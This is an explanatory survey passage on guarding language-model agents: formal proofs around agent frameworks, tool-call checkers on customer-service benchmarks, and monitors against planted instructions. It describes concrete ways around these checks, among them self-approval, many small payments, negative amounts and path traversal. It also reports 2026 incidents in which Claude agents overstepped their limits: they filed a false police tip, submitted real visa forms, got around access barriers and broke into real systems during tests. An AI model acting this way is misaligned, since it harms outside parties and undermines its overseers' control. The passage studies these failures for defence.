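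Caution didn't always make the agent safer. In an aircraft-avoidance test, 8.3% of runs under the default shield were unsafe, above its 5% threshold. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent found an imperfect route early and collected a lot of data about it. The route then looked safer than less explored ones, so the shield kept the agent on it.

### Why open-ended agents are hard to shield

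Most of these methods need a finite list of the states that matter for safety, which marks the unsafe ones and gives the possible results of each action. The largest model in Heck and colleagues' experiments had about 87,000 states. Pranger and Könighofer's toolkit stores every state individually, which limits it to small models.

The list doesn't have to include everything the agent might encounter. The shield for the water tank works without a description of the heater. But the designer can safely leave something out only if they know it can't contribute to harm. That is feasible for a tank with one valve, but much harder for an open-ended agent, such as a language model that can send emails and run programs. The single action "run this script" covers every program the agent might write, and its effects depend on machines and people that the designer has never described. Whether an email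 causes harm depends on what its reader believes and then does, and nobody can list every state a reader might be in.

Missing probabilities are a smaller problem than missing states. The designer can replace an unknown probability with a range, or assume the worst as in the adversary test. But if a state is missing from the list, the designer can't set a range for the probability of reaching it, and the shield can't block actions that lead there. Learning the list from experience would also be difficult, because sampling methods need many trials of the same action in the same state, and an open-ended agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice.

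Designers can shield a narrow part of a learning agent's work if safety there depends on a few recorded facts. Some checks on language-model tool calls work this way. For example, if the system records whether the user has confirmed a payment, a shield can guarantee that the agent never sends an unconfirmed one. However, it would not detect that a fraudulent web page had tricked the user into confirming.

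## A proved boundary around a language-model agent (PocketFlow)

A check on payments like the one just described is possible because a language model only produces text and can't send money by itself. To let it act, developers surround it with ordinary software, called an agent framework, which turns the text into an action, carries it out and returns the result to the model. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved, without assuming anything about the model, that one such framework keeps to its policy.

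### From text to action

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill. The framework shows the model the request and a list of possible actions, and the model answers with something like

Pay(payee: "City Power", amount: 84)

This is a typed action, meaning that its kind comes from a fixed list and each field holds a value of a set type, such as a whole number for the amount. One part of the framework checks that the text has this form. Another decides whether to make the payment, contacts the bank, and adds the bank's reply to the model's next input.

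PocketFlow is a framework of about 100 lines of Python. In *I Built Pocket Flow, an LLM Framework in just 100 Lines*, its developer, Huang, describes an agent that answers questions by searching the web. The agent is a graph of nodes, small pieces of code that share a store of data. One node asks the model whether to search or answer. If the model chooses "search", PocketFlow follows the link with that label to a node that queries a search engine, then returns to the first node. If the model chooses "answer", the link leads to a node where the model writes the reply. PocketFlow has no built-in tools, so developers write their own code to contact the outside world.

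### A model that may return anything

Moon and Varshney wrote their proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The proof represents the language model as a procedure with a declared return type but no code, so Dafny must assume that the procedure could return any value of that type, an assumption known as "havoc". The proof therefore covers every action that fits the interface, in any order.

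The proof holds whether the model is mistaken, is following instructions that an attacker hid on a web page, or is trying to cause harm. It also holds for a model of any size, whereas the tools for proving neural controllers safe could handle only a few hundred units. A developer can replace the model with a newer one and keep the proof. This is the strongest case among code-level guarantees for learned agents, because the proof requires no assumptions about the model.

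PocketFlow's verified interface has four kinds of action. In simplified form, the proved limits are:

```
StartsWith(path, workspace_root)    for every file path read
tool in allowed_tools               for every tool called
step_count <= max_steps             at every point in the run
```

### How the theorem works

A payment policy shows how the theorem works. Suppose an agent may make no payment above $1,000 without a recorded approval.

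The proof uses two machines. The abstract machine is a short description of the policy. Its state is the list of approvals. When it receives a payment action, it emits the event "paid" if the amount is at most $1,000 or the list contains an approval for that payment. Otherwise it emits "no effect". The concrete machine describes the real program, including details such as logs and amounts stored in cents.

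For the abstract machine, one has to prove that every step satisfies the policy, whatever action arrives. Here there are only two cases, and both are immediate. One then has to prove that the concrete machine matches the abstract one:

- The two machines start in corresponding states.
- Whenever the states correspond and the concrete machine takes a step, the abstract machine can take a step with the same action. The two steps produce corresponding events and lead to corresponding states.
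- If the abstract step satisfies the policy, so does the concrete one.

The conclusion follows by induction over any sequence of actions. The concrete and abstract machines start in corresponding states, so the first concrete step has a matching abstract step. The abstract step satisfies the policy, so the concrete step does too. Both steps lead to states that correspond again, so the same argument applies to every later step. The correspondence is therefore an invariant, and the guarantee holds however long the machines run.

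If a programmer set the limit to 1,000,000 cents instead of 100,000, the program would make a $1,500 payment without approval. The same action would have no effect in the abstract machine, so the two steps wouldn't match and Dafny would reject the proof.

The theorem is only about safety, so whether an agent can still finish its work is a separate question.

### Many small payments

Suppose the account holds $20,000, and the model proposes twenty payments of $1,000. The policy permits each one, and together they empty the account. The proof is still correct, because the policy applies to each payment separately. Moon and Varshney call this kind of fault a property-completeness gap, meaning that the policy doesn't express everything its owner wanted.

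Such gaps are common in practice. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that planted instructions can lead an agent to make a series of calls that are ordinary individually but harmful together, while the defences supplied with agents mostly judge one call or prompt at a time. A single permitted payment can also be harmful. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a rule-based gate in a simulated bank with 288 combinations of a user's task and an attack. The gate refused every payment to the attacker's account, but in eight cases the attacker got the agent to pay someone the customer had paid before, which the rules allowed.

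To protect the account, the policy has to track the total. Let *spent* be the sum of all payments so far, and permit a payment of *x* only if it meets the old rule and

spent + x ≤ 5,000

The invariant is that *spent* never exceeds $5,000. It is true at the start, when *spent* is zero, and every permitted payment preserves it. The sixth payment of $1,000 fails the test, and $15,000 stays in the account.

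Because the model may return any value, the proof must also cover a payment of −$4,000. If the amount can be any whole number, this payment passes both tests and lowers *spent* to −$4,000. Nine payments of $1,000 then fit under the limit, and if the bank ignores the negative payment, $9,000 leaves the account. Ordinary testing might well miss this case, but an attempt to prove that no more than $5,000 can leave would fail on it, showing the programmer that the amount must be positive.

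The result also depends on when the program updates the total. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives the example of an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, the total is zero each time and all three are allowed. If it adds up requests, the third is refused. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a verified policy checker that counts each call against its limit before the call runs, and keeps it counted if the call fails. But its proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time. Moon and Varshney's model also leaves out concurrency, so a payment system would have to queue simultaneous requests for either proof to apply.

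Limits of this kind are already in commercial use. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a gateway that checks agents' tool calls from outside the agent's own code, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Some of its rules can keep a running total. But AWS warns in *Temporal policies* that the history covers a single session and that the caller supplies the session's identifier. With a cap of $5,000 per session, four sessions could empty the $20,000 account. AWS's automated analysis tools also don't support rules that use history, though they work on its simpler rules.

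### Where the approval comes from

If the model may take any action the interface allows, a condition that the model can make true by itself gives no protection. For example, if "record an approval" were one of the available actions, the model could approve its own payments and the theorem would still hold.

This mistake can be hard to notice. In an example from AWS's documentation, a rule permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent has looked up within the past hour. The rule keeps the money with the customer if the lookup works only for the customer's own accounts. If it works for any account, an agent under an attacker's influence can look up the attacker's account and then transfer money to it.

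Approvals therefore have to come from outside the model. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker in which the customer confirms on a trusted screen. Each confirmation applies to one exact action and works once. The guarantee holds only if every call that matters passes through the checker and the records the checker reads match the facts. PocketFlow's three limits don't need the second condition, because file paths, tool names and step counts are all inside the program. The payment policy does need it, so it depends on an assumption about the environment.

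A genuine approval can still rest on false information, for instance if the model shows a manager an invoice it has made up. According to Shivakumar and colleagues, their checker confirms that an approval exists and has not been used, but not that the reviewer judged correctly.

### Effects that go around the interface

The theorem is about events that the verified code emits. To apply it to the outside world, Moon and Varshney assume "effect exclusivity", meaning that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface.

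PocketFlow doesn't ensure this by itself. In Huang's search agent, the search node contacts the search engine directly from ordinary Python, and a node could contact a bank the same way. A developer who wants the guarantee has to send every external call through the verified loop and block all other routes. The loop must also be the version that Dafny compiles into Python from the verified source, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent built on Huang's original code.

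The interface also has to be narrow. Moon and Varshney concede that if one of its actions is "run this shell command", the guarantee is only as strong as the control over that action. Checking the text of the command isn't enough. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but the second leaks the inventory.

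Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests and records which files it opens. It then applies the policy to these observed effects and either keeps or discards the results. The check is therefore much more informative but less exact. For example, if the agent searches the whole disk for a word, the search opens secret files, so Tether treats the agent as having read them and blocks later actions.

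### Properties that an interface can enforce

The framework must also be able to check the property. Moon and Varshney call a property boundary-enforceable if it depends only on the action and its arguments, the resulting event, and the system's state before and after. Many serious harms can be described in these terms, including sending a model's weights to an unlisted destination, deleting files and tampering with monitoring software.

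A policy can limit whom the agent emails and how often, but it can't verify that a sentence such as "our bank details have changed" is true. It also doesn't cover what happens after the email arrives. If a customer believes the sentence and pays the wrong account, the agent's $5,000 limit doesn't apply because the agent made no payment.

The same difficulty arises with code, because an agent with permission to edit a file can insert a harmful line. Sistla and colleagues examined recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. They judged that in 28.2% of the runs from one and 22.1% from the other, recognising the agent's behaviour would require reading and understanding the content, which no formal monitor can do.

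A monitor that watches one run at a time also can't guarantee that a secret has no influence on what the agent sends. Suppose an agent is allowed to reply "yes" or "no" to an outsider, and it chooses based on whether a confidential merger is going ahead. Neither reply looks wrong on its own. Someone can detect the leak only by comparing a run where the merger is going ahead with one where it isn't.

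### Using language models to write the proof

Moon and Varshney built a pipeline in which Claude models read a PocketFlow program and write the safety property, the two machines and the proof. The step that writes the property receives only the interface and a template, because a model that sees the program might just describe what the code does, including its mistakes.

Before the final proof, the pipeline checks that the Dafny files are well formed and that Dafny rejects two altered versions of the proof. The first has its main content removed, and if Dafny accepted it, the property would be trivial. The second contains a deliberate error.

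They tried the pipeline on two programs, with and without the restriction on what the property-writing step could see. All four runs ended in a complete proof, and each path through a program took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to verify. But in one run without the restriction, the proved property did not limit which documents the program read. That program was allowed to read only documents on an approved list, while the template had fields only for file paths, tool calls and steps. With the restriction, the model recorded each document as a tool call, so the rule that every tool call must be on the approved list applied to documents. Without it, the model left the tool-call field empty because the program made no tool calls, and the rule was true only because there was nothing for it to apply to.

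This proof passed all three checks even though it covers no cases, the same defect as in the formalised statement about 3ˣ = 5. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that every list in the property can contain at least one item. Their results come from a very small framework, and they leave open whether the method will work for interfaces with dozens of actions.

### Faults below the interface

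The proof doesn't cover errors in Python, the operating system or the hardware. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let ordinary programs gain full control of a computer. It went unnoticed for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026.

Even the rule about file paths depends on the operating system. The proof guarantees that every path starts with the workspace folder, say `/work`. But `/work/../etc/passwd` also starts with `/work`, and it leads to the computer's list of user accounts because `..` means "go up one folder". If the program compares only the text, and nothing simplifies the path first, it will allow the agent to read that file.

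Moon and Varshney's answer is to run the verified framework inside a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. A sandbox that contains only the workspace folder would stop the agent from reading the real list, whatever path it used. The framework is still needed because a sandbox that lets the program connect to the bank generally can't distinguish a permitted payment from a forbidden one. Engineers test and review sandboxes but usually don't prove them correct, so there is no proof for the combined system as a whole.

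The PocketFlow paper argues that its guarantee, unlike one that depends on training, doesn't weaken as models become more capable, because it rests on fixed code. This is true of the theorem, but a more capable model is also more likely to find a path like the one above or a flaw in the sandbox, and to write the message that persuades a manager to approve a payment.

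## Blocking unsafe tool calls in customer-service agents (τ-bench)

PocketFlow's proved interface guarantees that an agent never carries out a forbidden action, but an agent that does nothing would meet that guarantee too. A customer-service agent also has to deal with the customer's request. Many developers try to make agents both safe and useful by placing a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker examines each proposed tool call, such as "cancel this reservation", and blocks it if it breaks a rule, so the agent has to try something else.

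Making each step safe makes the whole task safe if the checker compares each call with the full history, so that it catches harm that builds up across calls. But finishing the task is a liveness property, and blocking a call doesn't bring the agent closer to finishing.

### Airline and retail tasks with written rules

τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues released in 2024, is a benchmark for this kind of work. The agent gets a written policy and a set of tools that read or change a company's database. It talks to a simulated customer, played by another language model, who reveals the request a little at a time. The airline tasks concern reservations and the retail tasks concern orders. At the end, the benchmark compares the database with the correct final version.

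That comparison can't show whether the agent followed the policy along the way. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a $400 refund. The policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, check that the booking is less than 24 hours old, and get an explicit "yes" before cancelling.

- In a safe success, the agent does all of this and then cancels the flight.
- In an unsafe success, the agent cancels as soon as the customer asks. The booking happens to qualify, so the database ends up the same and the benchmark gives full marks.
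- In a failure, the agent never makes the correct change. For example, a checker blocks the cancellation because the customer hasn't agreed to it, and the agent keeps proposing the same call until it runs out of turns.

A block turns an unsafe success into a failure unless the agent finds a permitted way to finish. Suppose 100 runs without a checker produce 5 safe successes, 20 unsafe successes and 75 failures. A perfect checker would block the unsafe calls in all 20 unsafe runs. If the agent still finished safely in 4 of them, there would be 9 safe successes, no unsafe successes and 91 failures.

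### The Verifier Tax experiment

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) counted these outcomes for three agent designs in *The Verifier Tax*. In the simplest, a language model proposes a tool call and the system carries it out immediately. The second, Triad, divides the work among a planner, an actor that writes the call, and a checker that applies general rules. The third, Triad-Safety, also gives the checker the domain's rules. If the checker rejects a call, the actor receives the reason and tries again. After three rejections in one turn, the system accepts the last proposal by default.

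Within each design, the same model played every role. The two models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, are small and have publicly available weights. Each combination of model and design attempted each of 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times, for a total of 2,970 runs. An audit program marked a run as unsafe if the agent had changed something before verifying the customer's identity, acted without explicit agreement, or used an invented identifier.

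The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in safe and unsafe success. The rest failed.

| Model and domain | No checker | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0 safe, 22.7 unsafe | 0.7 safe, 24.7 unsafe | 0.0 safe, 23.3 unsafe |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0 safe, 21.2 unsafe | 0.0 safe, 20.0 unsafe | 0.6 safe, 20.9 unsafe |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7 safe, 28.0 unsafe | 5.3 safe, 20.7 unsafe | 4.7 safe, 20.7 unsafe |
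| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6 safe, 2.3 unsafe | 4.4 safe, 1.2 unsafe | 2.9 safe, 2.6 unsafe |

Safe success exceeded 5% in only one of the twelve combinations. The designs with a checker also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as the simplest design. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the average rose from 32,500 to 90,100 tokens per run. Sah and colleagues call this increase the verifier tax, though part of it comes from the planner, which the simplest design also lacks.

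### What the 94% interception rate counts

Sah and colleagues report that the checker intercepted up to 94% of violations and conclude that the agents usually couldn't find a safe alternative afterwards. Their introduction and conclusion describe the 94% as a share of episodes (complete runs), but the section that calculates it defines it as the share of rule-breaking proposals stopped, which was 94.1% for GPT-OSS-20B in retail. An agent that makes the same bad proposal three times therefore adds three interceptions, even if the system then accepts the proposal.

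Their explanation also fits the table poorly. GPT-OSS-20B's unsafe successes in retail fell only from 21.2% without a checker to 20.9% with Triad-Safety. If the checker had stopped nearly every violation and the agents had failed to recover, most unsafe successes would have become failures, as in the invented example. The checker must have missed most of the violations that made those successes unsafe.

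One likely reason is that most of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations involved inventing identifiers. In one run without a checker, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. According to Sah and colleagues, the system accepted this and the agent completed the task. The checker in the other designs might not have stopped it, because it was instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer's ID.

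They propose replacing this part of the checker with ordinary code that rejects any identifier the agent didn't get from an earlier tool result. The code would also have to accept identifiers the customer typed, because there are no tool results before the first lookup.

### How often the agents recovered

Some blocks worked as intended. In one airline run, the customer demanded a refund and insisted that they had booked 10 hours earlier, but the record showed that the booking was more than 24 hours old. The checker blocked the agent when it was about to issue the refund. The agent then explained the rule and eventually transferred the customer to human staff, which was the correct outcome.

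Sah and colleagues report recovery rates from 21% in the airline tasks to nearly zero in retail. The near-zero figure counts only rejections on safety grounds, and GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs had just three of those. On the paper's broader measure, which includes policy rejections, the Triad-Safety agents recovered in 17.4% of retail cases with GPT-OSS-20B and 6.1% with GLM-4-9B.

The agents failed most tasks even when nothing blocked them, so these rates also need a comparison. Across the 1,980 runs with a checker, the agents completed 21.3% of tasks when they encountered neither rejections nor tool errors, 18.7% with only rejections, 13.1% with only tool errors, and 7.7% with both. Rejections alone made little difference, although harder tasks may also lead to more rejections.

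The rule that accepts a call after three rejections hardly affected the results. It applied in only 28 runs, and counting those runs as failures removed one success. A greater weakness is that the checker and the actor are the same language model, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, as Ariane 5's identical guidance units did. Both models tested are also far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. They completed at most 29% of tasks, safely or unsafely, which left few successes for a checker to improve.

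In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) present the verifier tax as the most consequential finding in their field. They summarise it as "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR is the rate of safe success. The table above doesn't support this, because safe success was never lower with a checker than without one. They also suggest that agents look for other unsafe routes after a block, but the "John Doe" case isn't evidence for this, because no checker was running.

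They do rate the evidence for the claim as "Very Low", the lowest of the four levels in GRADE, a system medical researchers use to grade evidence. This rating means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. It is this low because the claim rests on one study, in one narrow kind of task, without confidence intervals for the main figures. They found no replication.

The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that when a small language model checks its own proposals, the work costs at least twice as much and most successes can still be unsafe. It doesn't show that reliable blocking prevents agents from finishing their work, because testing that requires a checker that rarely misses a violation.

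### Rules that ordinary code can check

Ordinary code can check a rule more reliably than a language model can if the rule refers only to recorded facts. AgentSpec, a rule language by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, works this way. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check, and a response. In the invented task, a call to cancel a reservation might trigger a rule that checks whether the agent has verified the customer's identity and blocks the call if it hasn't.

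According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec's developers reported that it prevented over 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. Each rule took milliseconds to check. A later comparison on customer-service tasks, described below, found much smaller effects.

Another system, Agent-C, intervenes while the model is still writing a call, ruling out any continuation that would break a rule. The model therefore produces a permitted call instead of having a finished one rejected. Dantas and colleagues report that with Agent-C, the share of GPT-5's runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task completion rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

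Some rules depend on the order of events or on where information came from. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* uses a monitor to check recorded runs against such rules, written in a temporal logic. Five general rules required earlier approval for any risky action, such as deleting something, moving money or sending data out. The monitor flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a collection in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one. In AgentDojo, where attackers plant text to take over an agent, it flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs.

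The false alarms occurred because the user in AgentDojo sends only one message, at the start, so the recordings contain no approvals. The rules therefore flagged every risky action, whether the user or an attacker wanted it. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

A more specific rule allowed a payment only if the payee had already appeared in the account's records. Compared with a rule that flagged every payment, it reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of the harmless banking runs, although there were only 25 of these, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%.

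But an attacker can also write text that looks like an account record. One planted line made the monitor accept the attacker's account in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. The researchers then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name appeared in the reply to a lookup the agent itself had made. This blocked the planted line completely without reducing detection. The new rule wouldn't help if an attacker controlled the system that answers the lookup.

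These tests used recordings, so no monitor stopped an agent. The tests measure how well the rules recognise attacks, but not how agents behave after a block.

### Verifying the plan before the agent acts

An agent can avoid many blocks if it plans a permitted route from the start. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a system that verifies the agent's plan before it makes any tool call and then monitors every call as well. One of its airline rules is

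∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

In words, before any call *c* cancels a reservation, another call *c′* must have checked the same reservation and confirmed that the customer hasn't flown any part of it.

A language model writes the plan as a small program with branches. Suppose the plan looks up the reservation, calculates its age, cancels it if it is at most 24 hours old, and refuses otherwise. Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, the language used for the PocketFlow proof, and adds a log of the calls made along each path. Dafny must prove that the log satisfies every rule at the end of every path. On the path that cancels, the log contains no check for flown flights, so the proof fails. The model receives the error and has up to eight retries to add the missing check.

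Dafny also proves that the plan can't get stuck. Here the two branches cover every possible age, so one of them always applies.

The agent may depart from a valid plan, so the monitor blocks any proposed call that would break a rule. The remaining steps of the plan then show the agent how to continue. The plan also helps enforce rules that require a later action, such as a rule for office tasks that the agent must read a file back after writing it. A monitor that only blocks calls can't make the agent do this, but the verifier can reject a plan that leaves the step out.

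He and colleagues tested Soteria on the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and on 43 file and terminal tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. They also translated their rules into AgentSpec's format for comparison. The table shows the percentage of τ²-bench tasks that each agent completed without breaking a rule.

| Model | Airline: no guardrail | Airline: AgentSpec | Airline: Soteria | Retail: no guardrail | Retail: AgentSpec | Retail: Soteria |
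|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0 | 36.0 | 62.0 | 34.2 | 32.5 | 45.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 37.7 | 90.4 |

Even without a guardrail, these models did far better than the two small ones in the Verifier Tax experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of the retail tasks and broke no rule in most of those. The two studies checked different lists of rules, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

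The AgentSpec columns are the best evidence here that blocking can reduce safe success. In the retail tasks, safe success fell slightly for three models and by nearly nine percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, but in the airline tasks it rose for three of the four models. Each figure comes from a single attempt at each task, and AgentSpec's own developers might have written more effective rules.

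### Whether Soteria removes the gap

No run with Soteria broke any of the rules, so every successful run was also safe. This follows from the design, because the monitor blocks exactly the violations that the scoring counts. When He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time for GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, agents with verified plans but no monitor still committed 12 violations. Adding the monitor removed them all, and task completion rose from 54% to 60%, so reliable blocking didn't reduce completion when the agent also had a plan. They didn't test the monitor without a plan, which would have shown more directly how blocking affects completion.

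The plan accounts for much of the improvement. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6 often gathered all the information it needed for a retail task and then passed the customer to a human instead of making the change. The plan specified which change to make and when.

Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec is less certain for the weakest model, GPT-5.4-mini. In five repeated airline tests with only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria still had no violations, while AgentSpec had about four per test.

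Agents also leave many tasks unfinished with Soteria. GPT-5.4-mini failed nearly two-thirds of the retail tasks. On Toolathlon, Soteria reduced Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate from 30.2% without a guardrail to 18.6%. It still produced more safe completions, since only 11.6% of the unguarded runs both finished and followed the rules.

Replanning at every turn of a conversation is also expensive. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 on average instead of $0.32. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43 because the agent wasted fewer steps.

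### Turning written rules into formal ones

All these systems need someone to translate the company's policy into formal rules. A language model can draft the rules, but the draft, like a software specification, may be well formed and still wrong. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) tested models on translating descriptions of simple planning problems, such as stacking blocks, into PDDL, a standard language for planning software. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were grammatically valid and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem.

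Roughly 70% of the translations were therefore solvable but wrong. A planner would produce a correct plan for each of these, but for a different problem from the one intended. To detect such errors, Zuo and colleagues converted the translation and a correct version into graphs and tested whether the graphs matched. A company formalising its policy for the first time has no correct version to compare with.

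Dantas and colleagues consider translation the main bottleneck for the whole field, and report that the best specially trained model in that study reached 34.2%. But they rate this figure "Very Low", like seven of the nine main claims they graded. It comes from one benchmark of toy problems, not safety rules. The figure is also getting old. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), giving a model a few worked examples raised the share of correct translations on the same benchmark from 26.7% to 41.7%.

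For Soteria, a language model drafted the rules and people checked them against the policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added missing ones while they were auditing the results. Even so, some of the formulas they published are looser than the policy. The policy on compensation allows $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula is

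amount = 100 × passengers  or  amount = 50 × passengers

A separate formula requires that the flight was cancelled or delayed, but nothing makes the amount depend on which of the two happened. A couple whose flight was delayed should get $100, but the monitor would also allow $200.

The cancellation rule has a similar gap. In one run without a guardrail, an agent upgraded a customer to business class because business tickets can always be cancelled, and then cancelled the ticket. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their published formulas would allow it if the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and checked that the customer hadn't flown.

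Their airline and retail rules cover only tool calls, so they also leave out the customer's explicit "yes", which τ-bench's policies require before any change. This omission could matter often. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports a keyword search of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs by older models, in which 88.7% contained a change to the database but only 52.5% contained words of permission from the customer beforehand. Such a search misses some ways of agreeing and may mistake other remarks for agreement. Enforcing the requirement would mean deciding whether "I suppose that's fine" means yes, which would probably take a language model again.

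## Language-model agents on the live internet in 2026

τ-bench contained everything its agents could affect, which was one database and one simulated customer. On the live internet, an agent can reach sites that nobody thought of when they designed its task, and the owners of those sites haven't agreed to take part. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published a series of cases in which their agents did things on real websites and servers that nobody had asked for.

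### Four kinds of unintended action

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups its cases into four kinds. Claude ran commands on other people's servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data protected by an access token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. The cases involved a university's server, a state agency's database and a police website, among others. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government.

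Most of the cases fit a pattern that Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around the restriction instead of stopping. The detailed examples came from ordinary web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum.

Anthropic found most of these cases by reviewing transcripts, the records of what a model read, wrote and did. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests, in which a model attacks a practice system and should have no internet access. Anthropic then added runs where Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that deliberately use the real web. It first looked for incidents as serious as the break-ins it had already reported, found none, and then searched for milder cases.

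Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. The cases therefore show what these agents can do but not how often they do it. In October, Anthropic was still scanning a much larger set of transcripts for its review.

### A false tip and 20 visa forms

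On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the site's form to indicate that it might have information about one of the murders. The police later found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

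In this account, nothing blocked the model, so persistence doesn't explain the case well. The task required the model to act on whatever page came up, and this page had a form that anyone could submit. The same behaviour would have been harmless on a page with a search box.

A closed test could have revealed the problem only if it had included a copy of this page or one like it. Because a form submitted in a closed test reaches no one, the graders would also have had to recognise that a made-up murder tip is harmful. If they were checking only whether the model completed its task, they might have counted the tip as a success.

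Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, helps to explain the delay. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

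*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports another case, in which Claude agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August after practice pages failed to load. Fortune describes what appears to be the same incident without naming the site, and adds that the model should have stopped before submitting anything.

Two features of the environment contributed to this behaviour. The practice page didn't load, and the agent could reach a real site. A closed test could easily include a page that fails to load, to see whether the agent looks for another way to continue. But testers may well treat the failed page as a fault in the test and discard the runs that would show this.

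Data that requires a token or a fee is harder to reproduce in a closed test. The agent exploited a weakness in a real barrier, so the test would need a barrier with a similar weakness. If the test barrier worked properly, the designer would only see the agent try and fail, and would have to treat the attempt itself as a warning.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

The more serious incidents happened in tests where the model's task was to attack something. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake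 to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner.

The models therefore had a false description of their environment. In one case, the fictional target also shared its name with a real website. Anthropic thinks the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real so they could keep believing they were in a simulation.

Anthropic tested how much this belief mattered by editing one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then rerunning the model from that point. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. The false description therefore can't be the whole explanation. The experiment also shows that a closed test can reproduce this behaviour, at least when it starts from a transcript of a real incident.

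Anthropic has since changed its advice on how to write the instructions for such tests. It asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the first instruction still applies if the environment turns out to be connected. The second would then be false, and may lead the model to doubt whether anything it sees is real. Evaluators should also confirm in advance that the task can be solved, because agents often look for workarounds when it can't.

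Finding the incidents was difficult too. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (roughly 2%) that were flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

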